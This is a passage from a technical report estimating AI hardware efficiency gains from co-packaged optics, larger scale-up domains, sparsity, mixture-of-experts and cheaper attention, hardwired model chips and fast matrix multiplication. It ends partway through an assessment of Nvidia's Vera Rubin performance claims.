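Some links vary the laser's own brightness instead of using a separate modulator. They usually use VCSELs, small lasers that shine straight up from the surface of a chip.

Much of the energy goes into the electrical path between the chip and the optics. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, a 200-gigabit signal can lose up to 22 dB on its way from a switch chip to a module at the front panel, so the module needs a signal processor to repair it. With the optics on the same package as the chip, the loss is about 4 dB. (NVIDIA also advertises "63x better signal integrity", which is the same 18 dB difference written as a ratio.)

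### Where the optics can sit

Pluggable modules sit at the edge of a switch or server, where a technician can swap them in minutes. Some versions leave out the signal processor and rely on a stronger SerDes in the chip. Co-packaged optics put the optical engine, which converts between electricity and light, on the same package as the chip. An optical chiplet is a small die beside the accelerator, joined to it by very short connections. A photonic interposer is a slab of silicon under the accelerator with modulators and light channels built in, so electrical signals travel less than a tenth of a millimetre before being converted to light.

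| Placement | Energy per bit | Power to send 0.9 TB/s | Bandwidth per mm of edge, one way | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper cable, for comparison | 5 pJ | 36 W | 0.8 Tb/s | 1–2 m |
| Pluggable module | 13.5–21 pJ | 97–151 W | 0.8 Tb/s | Hundreds of metres |
| Pluggable, no signal processor | 10–13 pJ | 72–94 W | 0.8 Tb/s | About 500 m |
| Co-packaged optics | 8–12 pJ | 58–86 W | 0.8–1.3 Tb/s | Kilometres |
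| Optical chiplet | Under 5 pJ | Under 36 W | 0.5–1 Tb/s per mm² of optics | Kilometres |
| Photonic interposer | 4.3 pJ | 31 W | 0.8 Tb/s, about 3 with more colours and faster lanes | Kilometres |

The lower energy figures for pluggable and co-packaged optics come from Kohli and Teissier (2026), who argue for VCSELs in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*. The higher ones come from *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025), by Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, who work for Lightmatter, a maker of photonic interposers. They count 5 picojoules for a long-range SerDes in co-packaged optics, even though the optical engine is on the same package, while Kohli and Teissier count 1.3. Using 1.3 reduces the interposer's advantage over co-packaged optics from 2.8x to 1.9x.

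The edge figures follow from Bernadskiy and colleagues' designs. A 200 Tb/s switch would need 256 millimetres of chip edge for its electrical connections, or 0.8 Tb/s per millimetre, but the largest die that lithography machines can print has a perimeter of only 118 millimetres. An interposer avoids this limit because its connections can sit anywhere under the chip. Its fibres still have to leave at the edge of the package, so its edge figure is initially no better. The designs differ more in area. For a GPU sending 32 Tb/s, Bernadskiy and colleagues estimate that pluggable modules would cover more than 20,000 square millimetres of circuit board, while co-packaged optics would add about 1,300 to the package and an interposer about 200.

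### How much energy is at stake

A GPU sending 0.9 TB/s sends 7.2 trillion bits a second, so each picojoule per bit costs 7.2 watts for every link the data crosses. Data going from one GPU to another in a rack crosses two links, one into the switch and one out. For a 72-GPU rack with all its links busy:

**72 GPUs × 7.2 Tb/s × 2 links × 1 pJ/bit ≈ 1 kW per picojoule per bit**

Bernadskiy and colleagues cite Nvidia's estimate that pluggable modules would have needed 20 kilowatts in its 120-kilowatt rack. This works out to 19 picojoules per bit, which is within the range in the table, so the formula seems sound.

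Copper links at 5 picojoules use about 5 kilowatts, or 4% of the rack's power, so even links that used no energy would improve the rack's efficiency by only about 1.04x. Today's co-packaged optics would lower efficiency slightly, because at 8 picojoules they use 3 kilowatts more than copper. Saving energy therefore can't be the main reason to put optics in a scale-up domain.

Energy per bit will matter more as bandwidth grows. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that Nvidia plans to increase bandwidth per rack from about 130 TB/s in the Blackwell generation to over 1,000 TB/s in the Feynman generation, due in 2028. At 1,000 TB/s, each picojoule per bit would add 8 kilowatts to a rack's power draw. Links as efficient as today's copper would draw 40 kilowatts. Pluggable modules, at 19 picojoules per bit, would draw about 150 kilowatts,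 so they would hardly be practical in such a rack.

The scale-out network already uses optics, so co-packaging them saves power. Nvidia puts a switch port at 25 watts with pluggable modules and 5 with co-packaged optics, although its earlier post gave 30 and 9. Nvidia says one switch replaces 64 modules. If that is the 102.4 Tb/s model, each module carries 1.6 Tb/s, and 25 watts is about 16 picojoules per bit, the figure Bernadskiy and colleagues use for a pluggable module. The 5 watts would be about 3 picojoules per bit, less than half of what either they or Kohli and Teissier give for co-packaged engines. The 5-watt figure may leave out part of the link, such as the laser.

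The estimated gain for a whole cluster depends on the cluster's size. Digital Citizen's *Nvidia's First Co Packaged Optics Switch Reaches Lambda* reports that co-packaged switches free 658 kilowatts in a cluster of 10,368 GPUs, enough to power about 470 more, or 4.5%. At 41,472 GPUs the gain rises to 7.6%, because a two-layer network of 144-port switches can connect at most 10,368 GPUs (144 × 144 ÷ 2) and bigger clusters need a third layer. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, estimate savings of up to 12% of total power for a 400,000-GPU deployment. Nearly half of that comes from using switches with more ports, so that the network needs one fewer layer. A 12% saving means 1.14x as much work for the same electricity.

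### The claim of a 20-fold gain

At the 2024 National Academies workshop, Miloš Popovic of Ayar Labs, a start-up that makes optical chiplets, described experiments in which optically connected GPUs split up a workload. The National Academies record gives a 20-fold improvement in energy efficiency but includes neither a baseline nor a description of the workload.

Savings in link energy can't explain a 20-fold gain for a whole system. That would require cutting energy use by 95%, and links take about 4% of the energy in a copper-connected rack and perhaps 17% in one with pluggable modules. The 20x could refer to the links alone, but Ayar Labs' chiplets, at just under 5 picojoules per bit, are only about four times as efficient as the least efficient pluggable modules.

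More likely, slow links in the baseline left the GPUs waiting most of the time while they kept drawing power. According to the record, the gain was largest with parallel programming across several processors, which fits this explanation. If so, the 20x gain came from better utilization, and its size depends on how poor the baseline was. A forecaster can't apply it to a well-run cluster, which may already use 35–50% of its peak speed and so can't gain more than 3x from better utilization.

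### What a larger domain is worth

Bernadskiy and colleagues simulated the training of a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 trillion parameters on 32,768 GPUs. One cluster used copper links to join the GPUs into domains of 144, with 14.4 Tb/s per GPU, the link speed of Nvidia's Rubin. The other used optical links to join them into domains of 512, with 32 Tb/s per GPU. Traffic between domains used Ethernet at 1.6 Tb/s.

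Another comparison used 512-GPU domains in both clusters, which isolates the effect of bandwidth. Dividing the total speedup by the bandwidth effect gives the speedup from the larger domain.

| Experts used per token | Total speedup | Bandwidth alone | Larger domain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 32 | 1.6x | 1.4x | 1.1x |
| 8 of 256 | 2.7x | 1.3x | 2.1x |

The setup suits a 512-GPU domain because, in every configuration, groups of 16 GPUs share the work and a complete set of experts takes 32 groups, or 512 GPUs. A 144-GPU domain holds only nine groups, so most of the traffic between experts must use a network nine times slower. A different way of splitting the model might lose much less. DeepSeek-V3 also has 256 experts, but they occupied only 64 GPUs, so a model like that would gain almost nothing from a 512-GPU domain.

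The simulation's result is plausible for models that don't fit in a rack, though. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite a measurement in which traffic between experts took 47% of the forward pass's time, even over links of 7.2 Tb/s. Eliminating that traffic would make the forward pass 1.9 times as fast.

The move from 8-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks has already tested the idea, but Nvidia's figures don't isolate the effect of the larger domain. Patel and colleagues recount that Nvidia credited that domain with 15 times the inference throughput of its previous-generation H200. The newer chip has about 2.5 times the H200's 8-bit arithmetic speed, which leaves a factor of roughly 6 for the domain, faster memory and better software combined.

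Large mixture-of-experts models gain most from optical links, in both training and serving. Models that fit on one chip gain nothing, and conventional models gain little because their tensor-parallel groups typically have 8 or 16 GPUs and already fit in a rack. Longer links also add delay. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre in glass, so a 30-metre link adds 150 nanoseconds, while Bernadskiy and colleagues put the total delay of a scale-up network at 100 to 250 nanoseconds. A larger domain could therefore slow the many small exchanges in decode.

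### What is available in late 2026

Optics between racks is a product, while optics for the accelerator's own links is mostly at the prototype stage.

| Company | Technology | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Co-packaged switches for the scale-out network | In production, over 10,000 GPUs connected at one site |
| Nvidia | Optical links between racks in a scale-up domain | Working prototype, planned for Rubin Ultra and Feynman |
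| Nvidia | Optical engines on the interposer | Prototype, for systems after 2028 |
| Broadcom | 51.2 Tb/s co-packaged switch | Meta has published reliability tests |
| Ayar Labs | Optical chiplets | On offer to chip designers |
| Lightmatter | Co-packaged optics for switches and accelerators | Shown in server trays in October 2026 |
| Google | Optical circuit switches | In use in its TPU pods |
| Huawei | 384-chip domain with pluggable modules | In use |

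The cloud company Lambda announced its deployment in Quebec in November 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, reports that throughput was identical to that of pluggable modules. Delays were 3.8% shorter within a rack and 10.1% shorter across a larger group of racks, and the optics ran at a median of 36°C instead of 51°C. EconoTimes' *Lambda cuts network delays in AI cluster tests, Nvidia says* (2026) points out that Nvidia's post on the tests gave no dates or duration. Delivery has also been delayed. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the first of these switches in the second half of that year, but Nvidia later moved the date to early 2026.

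For scale-up, NVIDIA plans to join eight racks of 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs into one domain of 576, with copper links inside each rack and optical links between racks. It has built a working prototype from Blackwell racks. The Feynman generation would double the domain to 1,152 GPUs. However, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, expect the 576-GPU system to sell only in low volume, for test purposes. The interposer prototype is further off. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs*, describes it as a way to increase bandwidth density and reduce power.

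Lightmatter demonstrated its optics and external lasers in trays for a standard open rack, according to Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026). The demonstration shows that the parts fit into a server, but Lightmatter hasn't yet shown a customer running AI work on them.

Google's optical circuit switches use mirrors to steer each beam of light from one fibre to another without converting it to electricity. Data crosses one optical link instead of two, which halves the energy per picojoule calculated above. But the mirrors set up fixed paths and can't send each token's data to a different chip, so they suit traffic that follows a regular pattern. Google's switches have 136 ports. Downing (2026), in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*, reports that the quantum-computing company PsiQuantum has a chip-based version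 that loses less light than its rivals but has only eight ports.

### Failures, repairs and cost

A technician can replace a failed pluggable module, but if an optical engine on a GPU's package fails, the owner may have to replace the whole GPU, so these engines need a very low failure rate.

The best field data come from Meta's tests of Broadcom's switches, which Kohli and Teissier summarise. Engines that each carry 0.8 Tb/s ran for over a million device-hours under stress without a link dropping out. Failures that a technician couldn't repair occurred at a rate below 66 per billion hours. A million device-hours is too few to establish a rate that low, so the figure must rely on other data or extrapolation from the stress conditions.

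If the rate held for GPUs, a B200 would need nine such engines and would suffer 594 failures per billion hours at most:

- Over five years, about 2.6% of GPUs would lose an engine.
- A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose one about every 17 hours.

At Meta's measured rate, faults of all kinds would interrupt a cluster that size roughly every 50 minutes, so engines on the GPUs would add about 5% to the interruptions, or 10% with the engines on the switches. That is tolerable, and pluggable modules are less reliable. Kohli and Teissier report that links with co-packaged optics ran about five times longer between failures than links with pluggable modules. They also say that fewer restarts could cut the cost of training by about 50%, which is too high. Reflection's Beam run lost 23% of its time to all causes combined, so perfect links couldn't have saved half its cost.

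Lasers are the weakest part of an optical link, because they fail more often than copper connections and are sensitive to heat. Nvidia and Lightmatter therefore keep them in separate modules outside the package, where they stay cooler and a technician can replace them. Kohli and Teissier calculate that adding 10% spare lanes would cut the failure rate of a 512-lane VCSEL array by about 10x. Microrings also need careful temperature control, since heat shifts the wavelength they respond to, and a GPU drawing 1,000 watts would expose them to much more heat than Lambda's switches do.

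*3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (2026) argues that packaging, yield, heat and reliability now limit the technology more than energy per bit does. Yield losses multiply because one bad part can ruin a whole package. For example, a 32 Tb/s GPU needs three of the optical engines in Bernadskiy and colleagues' co-packaged design. If each engine attaches successfully 98% of the time, about 6% of packages fail, and the expensive memory already on them is lost.

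Many companies are hedging with near-packaged optics, which put the optical engine on the circuit board close to the chip, where it is easier to replace. Analysts cited in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground* (James, 2026) expect these products to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

Cost is harder to estimate. Kohli and Teissier put pluggable modules at up to $3.50 per gigabit per second. At that price, the modules for one end of a B200's scale-up links would cost about $25,000. They forecast that simpler modules could cost $0.05 per gigabit per second in volume, a 70-fold fall that looks optimistic. Common standards would help by letting buyers choose between suppliers. In March 2026, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft joined a group to write one, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule*. Nvidia is also cutting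 its costs by using the same optical hardware in all three of its switch families, as Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) describes.

### Why copper stays inside the rack

Copper links have no lasers that can fail, and over the metre or so inside a rack they use less energy than today's co-packaged optics (CPO). Patel and colleagues describe Nvidia's approach in 2026 as "copper where they can, and optics where they must". They expect copper inside the rack through the Feynman generation, with optics only between racks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the 1,152-GPU system would be "all CPO", but NVIDIA (2026) describes Feynman's scale-up network as offering both copper and optics.

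The move to 448-gigabit lanes could displace copper, because Bernadskiy and colleagues expect passive copper cables to reach only tens of centimetres at that speed. Nvidia could avoid the problem for a while by adding more lanes at the current speed, as it did for Rubin, but the cables already take up much of the space in the rack. Rubin's rack has 5,000 of them, with a total length of more than two miles.

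### Which gains can recur

Moving the optics from the front panel to the package is a one-time gain, because the signal processor and most of the electrical loss can be removed only once. For large clusters, a forecast can include a gain of 1.04x to 1.14x for the scale-out network, phased in as new sites install switches with this design.

Energy per bit can keep falling after that. Kohli and Teissier estimate that arrays of slower VCSELs could reach about 0.75 picojoules per bit, a tenth of what today's co-packaged optics use, and laboratory engines have used even less. At today's bandwidth, though, optical links account for only a few percent of the system's energy, so a tenfold cut adds almost nothing to tokens per joule.

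Bandwidth is the part that can keep improving, through more colours per fibre, more fibres and denser packaging. Nvidia plans to raise bandwidth per rack from 130 TB/s in 2024 to over 1,000 TB/s in 2028, or about 67% a year. Peak arithmetic speed per chip has grown about 60% a year, so most of the extra bandwidth would go to preventing utilization from falling as chips get faster.

Enlarging a domain brings no further gain once all of a model's experts fit inside it. For training the largest mixture-of-experts models, a reasonable estimate is 1.1x to 2.1x, though the upper end depends on a simulation by a company that sells the technology. For everything else, 1.0x is a safer estimate. Larger domains work by raising utilization, so a forecast that already assumes training clusters will reach 35–50% of peak speed should include this gain only where utilization would otherwise fall short of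 that range.

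## Estimating what sparsity and model design can add

Faster memory and links let a chip spend more of its time computing, while sparsity and better model design reduce the FLOP needed per token. A chip can skip any multiplication by zero without changing the answer. Developers can also make a model sparser by deleting weights that hardly affect its output.

Dally expects the next chip gains to come from sparsity, partly because so much of it is unused. Nvidia's 2-of-4 scheme, described below, skips zeros only in the weights, and it can skip at most half of the weights. Dally said in 2023 that Nvidia needed "to do something with activations" and that weights could be sparser too, as Merritt reports in *Wide Horizons*. If half the weights and half the activations were zero, in unrelated places, only a quarter of the multiplications would be needed, for a possible gain of 4x. According to the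 National Academies record, building effective GPU hardware for sparse matrices still needs more research.

### Two zeros in every four weights

Nvidia introduced 2-of-4 sparsity with the A100, which requires at least two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions and selects the two matching activations. If the weights are 0, 5, 0 and −2 and the activations are 3, 1, 7 and 4, the chip computes only 5 × 1 and −2 × 4. Each group needs two multipliers instead of four, so the same number of multipliers processes twice as many weights.

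Blackwell chips still support sparsity, which is why the B200's advertised 8-bit speed is double its dense speed. A forecaster who starts from the advertised speed and also halves the FLOP per token for sparsity counts the gain from skipping zeros twice.

Few workloads get the full doubling. Models don't come with zeros in this pattern, so a developer has to prune the weights and then usually retrain the model to recover accuracy. Pruning weights doesn't speed up the products inside attention, which multiply activations by activations. Work that waits for memory also gains less. In the typical split from *Defying Moore*, arithmetic limits 64% of running time, so doubling arithmetic speed makes the whole program only about 1.5 times as fast.

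Pruning also saves memory, but the saving shrinks as numbers get narrower, because marking the position of each kept weight in a group of four takes 2 bits. With two weights kept, a group shrinks from 32 bits to 20 at 8 bits per weight, or 1.6x, but only from 16 bits to 12 at 4 bits per weight, or 1.33x. In the earlier decode example, with a 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits and 24 users, pruning would cut the bytes read per step from 190 GB to 164 GB and speed up decode by about 1.16x.

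A pruned model also has to beat a smaller dense one. A 70-billion-parameter model with half its weights removed has 35 billion left, and any chip can run an ordinary 35-billion-parameter model at full speed without special circuits. Removing whole neurons gives the developer such a model directly. Dally's slides describe Minitron, which Nvidia made by pruning a larger model and then training the smaller one to imitate it. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.5 on general knowledge and 36.2 on coding, against 65 and 28 for Llama 3, after training on 0.4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. (The 0.4 trillion leaves out the training of the larger model.)

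In a forecast, 2-of-4 sparsity provides no efficiency gain (1.0x) for most workloads and a gain of up to about 1.5x for inference on models that developers have pruned for it.

### Why irregular zeros are hard to use

Pruning usually harms a model less when the zeros can fall anywhere. But matrix hardware is efficient because every number arrives on a fixed schedule and the chip reuses it many times, and scattered zeros disrupt that schedule.

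One limit on the memory saved by sparsity is the space needed to store the positions of the nonzero weights. Suppose 90% of a model's 4-bit weights are zero, in random places. The nonzero values take 0.4 bits per original weight, but recording their positions takes at least another 0.47 bits with any encoding. Memory use therefore falls by at most 4.6x, instead of the 10x from counting the values alone.

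The other problem is idle circuits. Suppose 16 multipliers each handle 64 weights of this kind. Each has 6.4 nonzero weights on average, but the one with the most has about 11, and the others have to wait for it. The speedup is then about 6x instead of 10x, before counting the energy used to find the matching activations. Designers can add queues and let idle multipliers take over work, but those circuits use area and energy that more multipliers could have used. The 2-of-4 pattern avoids both problems by giving every group the same amount of work, but it limits the gain to 2x.

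### Mixture-of-experts models as sparsity

Mixture-of-experts models skip whole blocks of weights, called experts. A small routing network scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Each expert's matrices are dense, so the chip needs no index for each weight and its multipliers can work in lockstep. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters for each token, so it is 97% sparse on hardware with no support for sparsity.

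The energy for reading weights falls less than the energy for arithmetic. The table uses the A100 energy figures from Karfakis and colleagues, assumes 8-bit weights, and leaves out caches and communication.

| Model and users served together | Reading weights, per token | Arithmetic, per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion parameters, 1,000 users | 7 mJ | 98 mJ | 105 mJ |
| V4.1-Flash, 1,000 users | 58 mJ | 22 mJ | 80 mJ |
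| Dense, 70 billion parameters, 10,000 users | 1 mJ | 98 mJ | 99 mJ |
| V4.1-Flash, 10,000 users | 6 mJ | 22 mJ | 28 mJ |

V4.1-Flash does 4.4 times less arithmetic per token than the dense model, but it uses only 1.3 times less energy with 1,000 users, rising to 3.5 times less with 10,000. Because the two models differ in quality, the table shows where the energy goes but can't show how much energy the design would save at equal quality.

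Ma and Patterson write that mixture-of-experts designs let developers build much bigger models for a modest increase in training cost, but make inference harder by increasing memory use and communication.

This limits how much more efficiency can come from reducing active parameters. Halving V4.1-Flash's active parameters again would save 11 of its 80 millijoules at 1,000 users, a gain of 1.16x. Only very large services, or chips that use less energy to read memory, would get close to the full 2x.

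### Cheaper attention

In ordinary attention, each new token looks back at every earlier one, so the work grows with the length of the conversation. The most that cheaper attention can save therefore depends on that length. For a model built like Llama 3 70B, the work outside attention is about 140 billion FLOP per token:

| Conversation length | Attention, FLOP per token | Share of all arithmetic | Most that cheaper attention could save |
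|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 8 billion | 5% | 1.06x |
| 30,000 tokens | 80 billion | 36% | 1.6x |
| 300,000 tokens | 800 billion | 85% | 6.7x |

The potential savings are smaller in training. Attention made up about 28 of the 250 billion FLOP per token in DeepSeek-V3's training, so removing all of it would have reduced compute per token by a factor of 1.13.

State-space layers, such as Mamba, are one replacement for attention. Instead of keeping an entry for every earlier token, they update a fixed-size summary, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. In his slides, Dally rates these models as fast and small but "bad" at long context, because everything has to fit into the fixed memory. Once the summary drops a detail, the model can't look it up as it could with attention.

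Hybrids keep a few attention layers for such lookups. According to the slides, Nvidia's Hymba, a small hybrid, is nearly as efficient as a state-space model and as good as a Transformer over long contexts, but they give no measurements. Nvidia used the design in its larger Nemotron-H models in 2025 and reported that they matched Transformers of similar size while running up to three times as fast.

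A gain of that size is plausible in decode. If a hybrid replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in the 70-billion-parameter example, each conversation's cache would shrink from 5 GB to 1.25 GB, and a B200 could hold 97 conversations instead of 24. The chip would read about as many bytes per step as before, so it would produce four times as many tokens a second. The gain would be much smaller for short conversations or a single user.

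Sparse attention keeps the cache but reads less of it. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a short search key takes up 68 of each cache entry's 356 bytes. If the model scans all the keys and then reads only a few full entries, it reads about a fifth of the cache at each step. But the search may miss a token that full attention would have used.

These savings overlap with those from other methods. Replacing attention layers and sharing caches between layers both shrink the cache, so a model that already stores only 890 bytes per token can save little more. Hybrids can also lose part of the gain from 4-bit arithmetic, since the Mamba layers in Nemotron 3 Ultra needed 8 bits at their outputs. A forecast could use 1.0x to 1.1x for training, and 1.5x to 4x for decode with long conversations on models that still use ordinary attention. The upper end applies to models that haven't already shrunk their caches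 by other means.

### Chips built for one model

A chip can also avoid reading weights from memory if they are built into its circuits. The Canadian start-up Taalas announced such a chip, the HC1, in February 2026. It runs only Llama 3.1 8B, and Taalas lists 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, or about 6.6 transistors per parameter. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors to store one bit.

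The speeds come from the company. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the chip a technology demonstrator and attributes its 17,000 tokens a second per user to Taalas. Notebookcheck gives 16,960 tokens a second, 48 times the 353 it gives for Nvidia's B200. The B200 figure is believable, because reading 16 GB of 16-bit weights for each token would limit that chip to 500 tokens a second. But a B200 can serve many users with each read of the weights, so with 32 users it could in theory produce 16,000 tokens a second in total, ignoring their caches. The 48-fold gain is in speed for one user, and is weak evidence of a gain in tokens per joule or per dollar on a busy chip.

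Taalas says its server draws 2.5 kilowatts. Even if that server held one chip serving one user, it would use 0.15 joules per token, and more chips or users would lower the figure. On a model about a fifth of the size, Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured 0.99 joules per token on a B300 with one user and 0.35 with sixteen. The HC1 is therefore at least 7 times as efficient as the B300 with one user and at least 2.4 times as efficient as the B300 with sixteen.

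The gains over Cerebras appear larger. According to CNX Software (2026), the HC1 is about ten times as fast as the Cerebras chip, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. Together, the speed and power figures imply 100 times as many tokens per joule, but the comparison uses an 8-billion-parameter model, which is far too small to keep a whole wafer busy. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the speed advantage at 8x and the price at $0.0075 per million tokens, one-thirteenth of what Cerebras charges. It also cites a simulated 12,000 tokens per second per user for a multi-chip version running the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

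The drawback is that the base model is fixed, though users can adjust the context length and add small sets of fine-tuned weights. At the National Academies workshop, Vivienne Sze of MIT said that designers often prefer not to hard-code models because weights and architectures differ so much, and that it is hard to balance specialization against future-proofing (National Academies). Llama 3.1 was a year and a half old when Taalas announced the HC1.

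A hardwired chip's advantage depends on how long people want to use its model. Suppose the chip produces ten times as many tokens per year as a GPU of the same price, but demand for its model lasts one year while the GPU stays useful for five. The hardwired chip then produces twice as many tokens over its lifetime. If demand lasts only six months, the two produce the same number.

Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. At the HC1's density, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 552 billion parameters would take 69 chips, and each token would use about 3% of the weights. Inactive weights are cheap to store in a memory chip, but on a hardwired chip they take up expensive logic silicon.

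A chip that fixes the architecture but can load new weights, like the design by Manohararajah and Thangarasa, is less risky than one that also fixes the weights. It still becomes obsolete if developers switch to a different kind of attention, which they have been doing. For now, single-model chips fit small models that a company expects to use unchanged for years, and a forecast for frontier models should assign them a multiplier of 1.0x, meaning no efficiency gain.

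### Faster matrix multiplication

Everything so far assumes the ordinary way of multiplying matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two matrices, each cut into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying the method again to each of those block multiplications takes 49 smaller ones instead of 64. Counting multiplications alone, the speedup is 1.14x for one level and 1.31x for two. The extra additions the method needs make the real speedup lower.

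Repeating the trick indefinitely lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof, formalized in the proof-checking program Lean, that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof also shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices of any size takes at least n^(9/4) ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices that is 67 million, about a thousandth of the 69 billion in the ordinary method.

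The theorem therefore leaves plenty of room for improvement in principle, but nobody has an algorithm that gets near the minimum at that size. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit method that approaches the exponent, but calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. A method that takes K × n^(9/4) operations beats the ordinary one only when n exceeds K^(4/3). With a K of one million, the matrices would need more than 100 million rows. Maier concludes that the result won't change practical computing.

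Strassen-type methods speed up matrix multiplication at the sizes models use, on some chips. In *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Tencent tested 960 matrix shapes based on three models. On Nvidia's H20, a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory, multiplication was 7.5% faster on average in BF16 and 7.6% faster in FP8. Prefill was 12.2% faster in BF16 and 11.5% faster in FP8.

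The extra additions create extra memory traffic, which is why the gain depends on the chip. Zhu and colleagues derive a condition for when the saving outweighs the traffic. For square matrices and one level of Strassen it reduces to:

**n > 26 × peak FLOP/s ÷ numbers read from memory per second**

| Chip | Smallest n that gains, 16-bit | Measured with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1,900 | Same speed or faster |
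| H200 | 10,700 | 10–15% slower |
| H100 | 15,400 | 11–21% slower |
| B200 | 16,300 | No measurement |

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) made the measurements with their own code in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8*, and the results fit the formula's ranking. Inference allows the weights to be combined in advance, which lowers the B200's threshold to about 9,400. Many matrices in large models are still smaller than that, and the threshold rises whenever arithmetic speed grows faster than memory bandwidth.

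Rounding is the other obstacle. Strassen's method multiplies sums of blocks and relies on unwanted terms cancelling exactly, which they don't when the sums are rounded. Xie and colleagues proved that, in their model of rounding error, every seven-multiplication method has at least 5/3 times the typical error of ordinary multiplication. Strassen's original version has twice the error, and each further level of recursion multiplies it again. On two models with about 70 billion parameters, their best version raised the loss by 0.049 and 0.122 over the unrounded model, increasing perplexity by 5% and 13%. Part of that increase comes from using 8-bit numbers at all, but it is large for a speedup of about 10%.

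Strassen's method can also leak information between tokens, which accuracy tests can miss. Each row of a model's activation matrix represents a token, so Strassen's sums mix different tokens, and rounding can leave traces of a later token in an earlier one's result. *Beyond Accuracy* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tested this by replacing only text that a model should not have been able to see. With two fast methods that had kept normal accuracy, the model changed its answer on 5.8% and 10% of multiple-choice questions, while ordinary 8-bit multiplication changed none. When two users' requests shared a batch, one user's output was enough to identify which of 32 candidate texts the other had sent.

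The team fixed this by using small integers, which can be added without rounding. The result exactly matches ordinary 8-bit integer multiplication, with 49 block multiplications instead of 64. In a serving system, it raised throughput by 1.2% to 5.6% on four models, far below the 31% implied by the operation count. Four-bit formats would make the fix harder, since the sum of two 4-bit numbers can need a fifth bit. A forecast should therefore use 1.0x for current flagship chips, and at most about 1.1x for prefill on chips with as much memory bandwidth relative to compute as the H20.

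## Checking the gain claimed for Nvidia's Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, is a good case for learning how to check a claimed gain because Nvidia published very different figures for it within a few months. In July 2026, Nvidia claimed about 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as its Grace Blackwell racks, at a tenth of the cost per token (Hsiao, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026). In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) raised the claim to as much as 30 times the throughput per megawatt and 35 times lower token cost on agentic coding.

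The July baseline was GB200, the original Blackwell rack, while the August baseline was the newer GB300, which has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin's lead over GB300 should be smaller than its lead over GB200, but the lead claimed in August is three times larger than the one claimed in July.

### What the specifications allow

| Per GPU, except power | Rubin | Gain over GB200 | Gain over GB300 |
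|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, dense | 17,500 trillion FLOP/s | 3.5x | 3.5x |
| 4-bit speed, headline | 50,000 trillion FLOP/s | 5x | 3.3x |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4x | 2.4x |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 1.5x | 1x |
| Link bandwidth | Up to 3.6 TB/s | 1.7x–2x | 1.7x–2x |
| Power reserved per rack | 136 kW | 1.1x | 1.1x–1.4x |

The lower link figure comes from vLLM (2026), a post Nvidia helped write about running the vLLM serving software on Rubin. Older articles give 2.8x for memory bandwidth because they came out before Nvidia cut the memory speed.

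Power is the least certain row in the table. The power Nvidia reserves for a rack rose only from 125 to 136 kilowatts, but figures in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, imply the 1.4x in the table. At one operating point, the analysis finds that Rubin produces 5 times as many tokens per dollar as GB300 and 5.4 times as many per megawatt. It also estimates that a Rubin GPU costs 1.5 times as much per hour. Rubin's output per GPU must then be about 7.6 times GB300's, and its power per GPU about 1.4 times.

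If both systems run the same batch of requests in the same way, each part of the work can speed up by at most the gain in its row of the table. Over GB200, the gain per megawatt can reach about 2.2x for work limited by memory bandwidth and at most 4.6x for work limited by 4-bit arithmetic. Over GB300, it can reach 1.7x to 2.1x for memory-limited work and at most about 3.1x for any work. The hardware alone therefore can't produce either headline gain, so the rest has to come from software or from how the comparison is set up.

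### The 10x claim

The cloud company CoreWeave ran the test behind the July claim on a pre-production rack from Dell. The test used DeepSeek-R1 with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, and each user received about 150 tokens a second. The GB200 results were from 2025.

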